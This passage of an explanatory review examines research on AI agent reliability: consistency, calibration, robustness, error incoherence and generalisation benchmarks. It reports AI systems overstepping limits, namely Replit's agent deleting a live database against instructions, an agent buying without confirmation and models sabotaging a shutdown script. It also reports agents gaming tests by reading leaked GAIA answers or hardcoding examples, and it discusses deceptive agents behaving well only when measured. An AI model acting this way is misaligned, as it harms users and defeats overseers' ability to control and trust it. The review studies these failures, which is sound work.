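After each run, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, with the record of the run still in its context. GPT-4o read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

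With so few tasks, small differences between agents' success rates could be due to chance. Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for an agent's success rate on 165 tasks and about 27 points on 26 tasks.

### Large gains in accuracy, smaller ones in reliability

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the final scores. The table compares one of the oldest models with the newest, averaged over both benchmarks.

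| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Calling a rise from 0.69 to 0.85 "small" is debatable, since it closes about half the gap to a perfect score. But roughly four fifths of the rise comes from predictability, while consistency and robustness each rose by only 0.05. Rabanser and colleagues also found that the gains varied by task, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

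A large gain in accuracy can come with only a small gain in consistency. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 60.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5* and *GPT-5.2* pages.

These figures are consistent with three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. With three runs, a task scores 1 if the results agree and 1/9 if they don't. If so, GPT-5.2's runs agreed on 20 of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5's on 21. GPT-5.5 was less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench, with combined consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

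The researchers' first formula mistakenly scored a task as 0 unless every run agreed, so the old scores equal the share of tasks on which all runs had the same result. Princeton's *Benchmark* table for the 26 τ-bench tasks still uses that formula. Its scores for the 13 models tested at that time range from 0.31 to 0.77, which means all runs agreed on 8 to 20 tasks, depending on the model.

Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Across the 15 models, consistency scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can differ more.

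Safety improved more clearly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives a compliance score of 0.359 on τ-bench, meaning the agent broke a rule in 64% of tasks. GPT-5.5 broke one in about 6%, but the average severity of its violations was 0.6, above the weight for a medium violation. The most common violations across models were incorrect charges and refunds.

### Confidence and the effect of accuracy

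Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved in recent models and that discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives GAIA results for two older models and their successors.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Predictability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
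| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

An agent's calibration score can improve without the agent getting any better at recognizing when it fails. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its squared error is 0 on each success and 1 on each failure, so its predictability score equals its accuracy. Its calibration score also equals its accuracy, so both scores rise as the agent succeeds more often, while its discrimination stays at 0.5, no better than chance.

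Gemini 3.5 Flash comes close to this pattern, with an accuracy of 79.2%, a calibration of 0.79 and a discrimination of 0.57. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less well calibrated but much better at giving higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, so its ratings would have been more useful for deciding which answers to check.

The researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but the predictability measure rises with accuracy even if an agent's self-knowledge stays the same. This is a problem for the overall reliability score, because predictability accounted for most of its gain.

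Some agents rate their confidence more accurately. The highest-ranked agent in Princeton's *Benchmark* table for GAIA was right on 68.5% of tasks, with a calibration of 0.97 and a discrimination of 0.80. Its predictability score was 0.84. Reporting 68.5% confidence on every task would have scored about 0.78, so its ratings contained information about individual tasks.

On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were of little use for choosing which tasks to accept. The researchers sorted tasks by confidence and calculated an agent's accuracy on the remaining tasks if it handed over those with the lowest ratings. For most models, the result was indistinguishable from handing over tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

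### Paraphrases and broken tools

The 15 agents' average robustness on GAIA was 0.97 to tool faults and 0.98 to format changes, but only 0.82 to paraphrased instructions. The highest-ranked agent kept 77% of its accuracy when the instructions were paraphrased, so its success rate fell from 68.5% to about 53%.

Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since one might expect an agent that copes with a failed tool to cope with a typo. They point out that paraphrases do little harm to most frontier models' performance on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions are valid and a slight misreading does little damage. On GAIA, the same misreading can start a different line of web searches, and each later step builds on it.

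The faults also reached agents much less often than the 20% rate suggests. In the code printed in the paper, the software that introduces a fault then retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%. An agent would see a fault in about 2% of its calls, and over 20 calls it would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing any.

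The format changes were mild too. When an agent used a renamed parameter, software translated it back before carrying out the request, so the environment never changed. None of the tests gave a tool a new rule or altered what counted as success. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the scores near the maximum come from tests of a narrow set of disturbances. They call for benchmarks that automatically generate new versions of tools and databases.

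The paraphrases may have differed in difficulty from the originals. One GAIA-style example in the paper is a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Its paraphrase names both Paris and France, which gives away two steps of the reasoning. Other paraphrases could make a task harder by losing a detail. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only filter they describe removes formatting debris and paraphrases under ten characters long. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from paraphrases that made the tasks harder.

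### Why identical runs differ

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's choice of words is. At zero, the model always chooses the word it calculates to be most likely. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature to zero where they could, but the agents' runs still differed.

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In common computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Providers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. Batch size and how work is scheduled on the chips can both change the order of the calculations.

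Such differences rarely matter on their own. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. For an agent, that word may be part of a search query, in which case different pages enter the record and the two runs can move further apart with each step.

Someone who knew the exact state of the servers could in principle predict these differences. Users don't have that information, so the variation is effectively random to them.

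Other variation has more ordinary sources. Providers don't let users set the temperature of reasoning models, so the researchers kept the default settings, which may introduce randomness. Web pages can change between GAIA runs, and the simulated customer in τ-bench may respond differently. The researchers add that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use, because some agents need a higher temperature for their best accuracy.

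### Consistent failure and the choice of weights

An agent can score high on consistency by failing the same tasks every time. Claude 3 Haiku solved only 12.9% of GAIA tasks, but its outcome consistency was 0.84, tied for the highest of any agent. Low accuracy can also raise an agent's robustness score, because there is little accuracy to lose when conditions change. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku solved 20.5% of tasks and had a robustness score of 0.98.

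Rabanser and colleagues intend their scores to be read alongside accuracy. They argue that an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks, like the patterned invoice agent, is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably at the same rate.

An agent's accuracy limits how low its outcome consistency can be. If its average success rate is a, its consistency can't be below (2a − 1)². On GAIA, that minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.07 for GPT-5.5, which solved 62.8% of the tasks. Comparing the consistency of a very weak agent with that of a middling one therefore favours the weak one. The same effect may explain why some agents became more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks, where the researchers suspect that low accuracy led to repeated failure.

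The number of runs also affects the scores. If every task were a coin toss, chance agreement between runs would still give an average score of 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. The scores are therefore slightly too high for agents whose results vary.

The overall ranking depends on weighting the three dimensions equally. One agent leads on predictability and another on consistency. The most robust agent, with a robustness score of 0.99, is accurate only 50.3% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues describe the weights as a default that users should adapt. A bank may want an agent to follow the same steps each time so that auditors can check them, whereas someone looking for ideas may want different suggestions from each run. When varied output is useful, the researchers recommend leaving out some consistency measures.

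### Faulty answer keys and leaked answers

A benchmark with errors in its answer key can make a good agent look unreliable. The researchers removed 24 tasks from τ-bench. Some had answer keys with the wrong passenger details, some had keys that required cancellations the airline's policy forbids, and some had requests involving dates already in the past.

GPT-5.2's scores at its highest reasoning setting show the effect. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration of 0.68 on all 50 tasks, compared with 67.7% and 0.81 on the 26 verified tasks. An agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the answer key marks it wrong. The removed tasks may have been harder as well as flawed, which could explain some of the increase.

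Predictability and safety scores improved for almost every model on the verified tasks. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably, which makes sense because both compare an agent with itself. An agent that gives the same correct answer five times will get the same mark each time, even if the answer key is wrong.

Princeton's researchers found that agents could look up the answers to the GAIA benchmark. A file in a folder the agents could open contained each task's correct answer, and the paths of attached files included the benchmark's name. In many cases, agents went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The researchers blocked these routes before producing the final results.

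They also added a missing software component whose absence had made agents fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet. Under the consistency formula, those failures would have counted as perfectly reliable behaviour.

### Warnings before real failures

Rabanser and colleagues describe three incidents that their measures might have predicted. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

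For each case, the researchers name tests that could have exposed the weakness before release. Rephrasing Replit's instructions would have shown whether the ban on deletion still held. Checking Operator's compliance could have caught purchases made without confirmation. Measuring the chatbot's calibration would have shown that it was too confident in its wrong answers, and repeating questions would have shown that it gave conflicting advice.

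These suggestions are plausible, but the researchers made them after the incidents and did not run the tests on the systems involved. The last one works only if the chatbot's answers varied, because a chatbot that gave the same illegal advice every time would have scored perfectly on consistency. The compliance check also needs a tester who has thought of the relevant rule and included situations that tempt the agent to break it.

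The confidence ratings are also limited as a warning because the agents gave them after acting. By then, an agent may already have issued a refund or deleted a database. A person can use the ratings to choose which finished work to check, but would need something like an assessor's forecast to help decide whether to start a task. The researchers chose this method because anyone who uses a commercial model can apply it. Alternatives such as examining a model's internal probabilities, training a separate predictor or paying for a second model to judge the run are often unavailable or expensive.

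How much unpredictable failures matter depends largely on whether a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from capability because current agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep creating harder benchmarks as agents improve. They accept that separate measurement would be unnecessary for an agent that never failed, since it would be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by always reporting complete certainty.

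They also argue that agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, and the GAIA results support this. Two agents solved 33.2% and 34.4% of the tasks. The first kept 62% of its accuracy when tools failed and 73% when the instructions changed, while the second lost no accuracy in either test.

The results come from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold. Rabanser and colleagues say that other scaffolds could change the reliability results, as Starace found they did for accuracy on GAIA. In late November 2026, the tracker still covered only the original 15 models, and the researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 or the stronger models that followed it.

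Other groups have published repeated runs of some recent models. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* compares 18 models on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 came first, solving 52% of the tasks in all five runs. The most generous scoring method raised its result to only about 60%. If that score counts any task solved at least once, GPT-5.5 never solved about 40% of the tasks, and solved only about 8% in some runs but not all.

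Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a web-development framework. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once. With three runs per task, it must have failed one task all three times and solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. Its outcome consistency would be between 0.92 and 0.96, higher than any average score in Princeton's tracker. The scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different, and the formula can't give a score below 0.71 at 92% accuracy.

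## Whether failures are systematic or random

Consistency scores measure how often an agent's runs agree, but not whether it repeats the same mistake or makes a different one each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how systematic the failures of several language models are and examined how this changes as models get larger and tasks get longer.

The question comes from a debate about very capable AI. Many researchers worry that such a system would steadily and skilfully pursue a wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did on a small scale. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-wrote the paper, pointed out that this worry assumes extremely coherent behaviour. Humans are intelligent but often act inconsistently and undermine their own aims.

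### Bias, variance and incoherence

Suppose a tester runs an agent many times on the same task. Bias is the gap between the agent's average result and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of the runs around that average. If the tester measures error as a squared difference, the two parts add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error, with each summed over all tasks. A value of 0 means all the error is systematic. A value near 1 means almost all the error comes from variation between runs.

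The two hypothetical invoice agents both fail on 10% of invoices, but their errors divide differently between bias and variance. With a success scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the patterned agent averages 0 on scans because it always fails on them. Its runs never differ, so all of its error is bias. The erratic agent averages 0.9 on every invoice, so its bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

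| | Patterned agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Incoherence | 0 | 0.9 |

With this pass-or-fail scoring, incoherence is the share of failures that a retry would be expected to fix. If an agent passes a task with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p) and its error is 1 − p, so the ratio of variance to error is p. A retry would fix nine in ten of the erratic agent's failures and none of the patterned agent's.

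An overseer who knows that the patterned agent has trouble with scans can give the scans to a person instead. But repeated runs alone would never reveal the problem, because they all produce the same result, so someone has to compare the results with correct ones.

The overseer can expect the erratic agent to fail on about 100 of 1,000 invoices, and usually between 80 and 120, but can't predict which ones. Running each invoice three times and taking the majority result would cut the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%. This works only if the attempts have no consequences, since a majority vote can't reverse a payment already sent to the wrong account.

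### Longer runs, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and questions about a model's attitude to topics like being shut down. The models also worked as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with a limit of 250 messages per attempt.

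The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question or task. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each set. For the software tasks, they ran each agent 30 times and recorded which of the project's automatic tests its code passed.

They then grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned on average, or by how many actions an agent took, and found more incoherence in the groups with longer reasoning or more actions. Questions that lead to longer reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers also split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although accuracy was similar in both halves. The same was true of the software agents when they took more actions than usual on a task.

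Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because they had more chance to notice and correct errors. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced incoherence much more. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the within-question result. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, which would be a property of the questions and not of the models. The experiment can't rule this out. The association is still useful for forecasting, because an unusually long run is a sign that another attempt might end differently.

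### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors became less incoherent on the easiest questions. On the hardest, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions and so made up a larger share of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise in incoherence.

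In a separate experiment, the researchers trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the best value of some quantity. Here the optimizer moved towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. Each model learned from 20,000 paths to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position. The researchers then started each model from 4,096 new positions and let it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

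Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The models' output was deterministic, so variance here came from differences between starting positions, whereas in the other experiments it came from repeated attempts at the same task.

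The paper also includes an earlier survey by Sohl-Dickstein. One group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The rankings came from 11 people and are evidence about their opinions more than about AI behaviour.

### Accidents instead of plots

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

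Part of the argument for expecting random failures is theoretical. A language model produces a sequence of states, each depending on the last, and very few possible systems of this kind optimize a fixed goal. Developers have to train a model to do so, just as they have to train it to pursue the right goal. Variance also tends to build up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, and many real actions can't be undone.

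The researchers divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. If both variance and the first gap shrink as models improve, the second gap will dominate. They therefore recommend relatively more work on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

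The argument that very few systems are coherent optimizers is weak, because very few systems write grammatical English either, and training routinely produces ones that do. The LessWrong user RobertM makes this objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, quoting an answer from Claude. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this was the point, since developers have to work hard for every interesting property. His reply is a reason not to assume that coherent optimization will appear without effort, but companies are already working hard on agents that can complete long tasks.

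### A ratio that can rise as errors fall

Incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how large the error is. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is almost perfectly incoherent by this measure but hardly ever wrong.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could produce the result on model size. For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squared differences. If each sample is a single letter, the model's "average" answer then falls almost entirely on its most common choice. When that choice is correct, bias disappears and all the error counts as variance. A model that is right eight times in nine scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scores 0.125.

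Over a set of questions, the ratio is roughly the number of samples that depart from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Consider two imaginary models on 100 questions:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 40 questions | 5 questions |
| Sometimes wrong | 20 questions, right 70% of the time | 20 questions, right 80% of the time |
| Always right | 40 questions | 75 questions |
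| Expected wrong answers per attempt at the set | 46 | 9 |
| Expected departures from the usual answer | 6 | 4 |
| Incoherence | 0.13 | 0.44 |

The larger model makes fewer errors and changes its answer less often, but its incoherence is more than three times as high.

Graham and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, four other measures, including how often two samples disagree, were all lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. So in some families, departures from the model's usual answer make up a larger share of the few errors that larger models still make, but the evidence doesn't show that larger models behave more erratically.

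Sohl-Dickstein had already defended measuring the make-up of errors, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce the number of errors, so the open question is what the remaining ones will look like. He accepted that the relationship with model size is complex and called the effect of reasoning length "extremely robust". Graham and colleagues' criticism applies less to the effect of length, because accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning and about equal when longer and shorter reasoning on the same question were compared.

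### Varying answers and varying goals

An agent can give different answers while its goal stays the same, and Graham and colleagues discuss two common reasons. The instructions may be ambiguous, so the agent interprets them differently from run to run. In one experiment they cite, models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. The resistance largely disappeared when other researchers made clear that accepting shutdown took priority. A model may also be indifferent between the options it has to choose from. When researchers added a neutral option to questions about whose lives to save, GPT-4o chose it every time.

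To reduce both effects, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, and sampled each model 20 times. A second model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 standard OpenAI and Anthropic models took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. This suggests some of the variation in other tests comes from unclear or unimportant questions. But the models were answering questions rather than carrying out tasks, and the researchers chose questions on which a well-trained model should be consistent.

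Random behaviour can be the best way to pursue a fixed goal. A commenter on RobertM's essay notes that the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to choose moves at random, because a predictable player loses.

Systematic errors don't prove that a model has the wrong goal. Some of the small models trained to imitate the optimizer stalled far from the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may have learned a false fact.

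*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to separate some of these causes. A tester would rerun an agent's failures, repeating the important instructions just before the bad decision. If the agent then acted correctly, it had probably lost track of them. Next, the tester would give the agent a tool for requesting more information, to find failures in which it hadn't looked for that information. Failures that persisted after both changes might reflect a real problem with the agent's values. The essay predicts that most incoherent failures happen because the agent loses track of instructions, but it reports no test of this.

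In a comment on RobertM's essay, David Johnston defends a weaker link between variance and goals. He argues that a highly capable system with a wrong goal should usually know the best way to pursue it and has little reason to vary its behaviour, so its failures should be consistent. Mostly inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind, though Johnston calls the paper's evidence on this point extremely weak. One of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The latest version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

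### From short benchmarks to long tasks

Most of the paper's evidence comes from single questions, and even its software tasks are short compared with work that lasts days. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed agents on Toolathlon, a benchmark whose tasks take about 20 rounds of tool use. Twenty-two models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Models failed all three attempts in 65.0% of model-task pairs, succeeded in all three in 12.5% and had mixed results in 22.5%.

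These counts give an incoherence of only about 0.1 on the pass-or-fail measure, so retrying once would fix roughly one failure in ten. Many of the tasks were too hard for the models, and the best model succeeded only 38.6% of the time. But Toloka's results for the much stronger GPT-5.5 followed a similar pattern, with far more tasks it never solved than tasks it solved only sometimes.

This shows that failures on long tasks need not be mostly random. It also shows a limit of scoring by outcome, because an agent that fails a task in three completely different ways has a variance of 0. It doesn't contradict the finding that incoherence rises with length, which compares longer and shorter runs within the same set of tasks.

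Lee's mixed cases fit the idea that variation builds up during a run. Successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task used similar sets of tools for the first half, then diverged. When an agent made a tool call outside the set that successful runs typically used, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside that set too. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 points. But straying could be partly a symptom of failure, since an agent already in trouble may try unusual tools. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that runs tend to end either well or badly derailed, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

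### Why a low value doesn't mean safe

An agent that sends every payment to a thief's account and a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer both have an incoherence of 0. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this, and also argues that an agent hiding a wrong goal would appear in the measurements as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want.

That is true only if the tests include situations in which the agent acts on the goal. RobertM objects that a deceptive agent could behave well whenever someone is measuring it. Its few recorded errors would then be ordinary slips, so it would score as highly incoherent despite its hidden goal. As in CoinRun, more samples of the same test wouldn't reveal the goal.

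## How scores change in unfamiliar environments

Repeating a test can't show how an agent would behave elsewhere, so some researchers deliberately change the environment. Scores usually fall, and people often conclude that agents are unpredictable in new settings. That conclusion combines three claims: the average score falls, it is hard to predict by how much, and it is hard to predict which tasks the agent will fail.

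Each claim can be true without the others. If every agent loses 30 points in a new environment, anyone who has seen a few of them tested there can forecast the next agent's score. When there were more scanned invoices, the patterned agent's average score fell, but its failures were still predictable. The erratic agent's average did not change, and its failures remained random.

### Programs that benchmarks rarely use

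Benchmarks for agents that operate a computer mostly use popular programs. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GauntletBench, which uses five professional programs that such benchmarks rarely cover: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. Each program has 20 tasks, which test whether agents can follow changes over time, understand graphics and reason about three-dimensional space. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without expert training completed over 80%.

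Agents do far better on more familiar tests. The tracking site gentic.news reported in June 2026 that the best agent score on OSWorld-Verified, which uses ordinary desktop software, was 82.8%, compared with 72.4% for human experts.

These are two different tests, though. GauntletBench differs in the programs and abilities it requires, and probably in difficulty as well. An agent that can't judge depth in a picture will fail at 3D modelling however well it knows the program. The result supports the claim that agents score lower on average outside familiar benchmarks, but it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to unfamiliarity. It is also weak evidence that the drop was hard to foresee. Vysotskyi and colleagues call it contrary to widespread expectations, but they deliberately chose abilities that other benchmarks overlook.

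The 19.1% may be out of date because it predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Scores on another hard benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, have risen quickly. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. The paper that introduced it in June 2026, *OSWorld2.0*, reported a partial score (the average share of checkpoints passed) of 54.8%. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard later listed 77.67% for Claude Opus 5, which completed 44.33% of tasks in full. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%, though with modified tasks and grading, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*.

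### A game with hidden rules

The OSWorld 2.0 paper found that agents struggled most when a task depended on hidden information. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a game that poses this difficulty. The agent must collect three keys on a square grid and leave through a door before its steps run out, but it sees only the 5 × 5 area around it.

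Some tiles follow a rule that isn't in the instructions. If the agent has plenty of energy, interacting with such a tile produces a key half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes another hazard. Up to 20% of what the agent sees is wrong, and up to 10% of its moves fail. Every 25 steps the conditions change, every 50 steps the game moves the agent somewhere else, and every 100 steps the agent's own movement and sensing can become less reliable or use more resources.

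Five language models each played 50 random games on each of three grid sizes. The table gives the percentage they won.

| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The four stronger models together won 45% of games on the smallest grid and 31.5% on the largest. Their ranking also changed between grids. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the smallest and largest grids but third on the middle one, and GPT-5 mini overtook the larger GPT-5.2 on the largest grid by 15 wins to 13. Each score is based on 50 games, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, and chance could explain much of the changes in ranking.

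The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-5 mini won fewer games than most models, but on the largest grid it averaged 42 steps per win, compared with 85 for GPT-5.2.

Every game in the table had all the disturbances switched on, so the results don't show how much the disturbances lowered scores. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested four of the disturbances one at a time, and sometimes a disturbance seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the environment moved it every ten steps, perhaps because this let it explore without using its own steps. These tests used only five games per setting, so one extra win raises a score by 20 points.

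The study's best evidence about individual failures comes from a statistical model that used nine features of each game, such as the noise level and the distance to the door, to predict whether the agent would win. It was right about 60% of the time. Always predicting a loss would have been right for 63.5% of the four stronger AI models' games in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the researchers also trained the statistical model on the smaller tests, where win rates may have differed. Still, the game's settings apparently did little to help predict which games an agent would lose. Someone who could see the whole map or watch the opening moves might predict better.

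### Agents built from two examples

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents build other agents. Each coding agent, or builder, received a written requirement for a new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The builder could test the new agent on two example cases and see the scores. The researchers then ran the finished agent, with no further changes, on six unseen cases, some of which covered parts of the requirement that the examples had left out. A language model scored the results from 0 to 100.

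Five builders each attempted ten such tasks. In 11 of the 50 attempts, the finished agent scored at least 90 on the visible examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so a customer who saw a score of at least 90 had no reason to expect the agent to do better than average on them.

A low score can mean that the agent crashed or that its builder had fitted it to the examples. The researchers traced 270 runs on unseen cases, of which 157 (58%) failed a basic validity check and scored 0. Nearly all of these stopped with an error or ran out of time. The overall average was 11.2, so the valid runs must have averaged between about 23 and 30, which means that even agents that worked met only a small part of the requirement.

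Wang and colleagues then repeated all ten tasks with a longer time limit and a stricter requirement for a working agent. The average score was 70.3 on the visible examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases, where a third of the runs still produced no valid result. Leaving out those runs raises the unseen average to about 47, so by this estimate they account for about 16 points of the 39-point gap. An invalid run can also be a failure to generalise, as when an agent handles two examples and crashes on the next case.

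One of the 11 high-scoring agents had its two examples written directly into its code. The evidence that builders fitted agents to the tasks they could see is clearer in another set of tasks, where they tried to improve a working agent on an existing benchmark. On one benchmark, two builders wrote agents that sorted tasks by keyword and followed a prepared script for each category they had seen. One agent gained 8.1 points on the visible tasks and the other gained 59.4, but each lost about 15 points on the unseen tasks. Across all 25 attempts, the average gain was 13.1 points on visible tasks and 1.8 on unseen ones. The visible and unseen tasks came from the same pool, so a change of environment can't explain the difference. The scores on the visible tasks were misleading because the builders had used those tasks to improve their agents.

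Reading the agents' code did not show which ones would fail on unseen cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also scored the results, rated the finished agents' code. Excluding the weakest builder's agents, those that scored 0 on unseen cases had an average code rating of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the others. Repeating a build could also produce a very different agent. In three attempts at adding a feature to a tutoring program, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

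AgentSWE therefore supports all three claims, at least for an observer who has only the visible scores and the code. But someone who has read these results would expect low scores from the next agent built this way. The main comparison included no Claude or GPT-6 models, so current builders may do better.

### The same code under a stricter standard

In METR's comparisons, the environment and the agent's work stay the same and only the standard of success changes. Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge proposed code changes, called pull requests. Benchmarks usually replace the maintainers with automated tests.

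For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, while the original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks.

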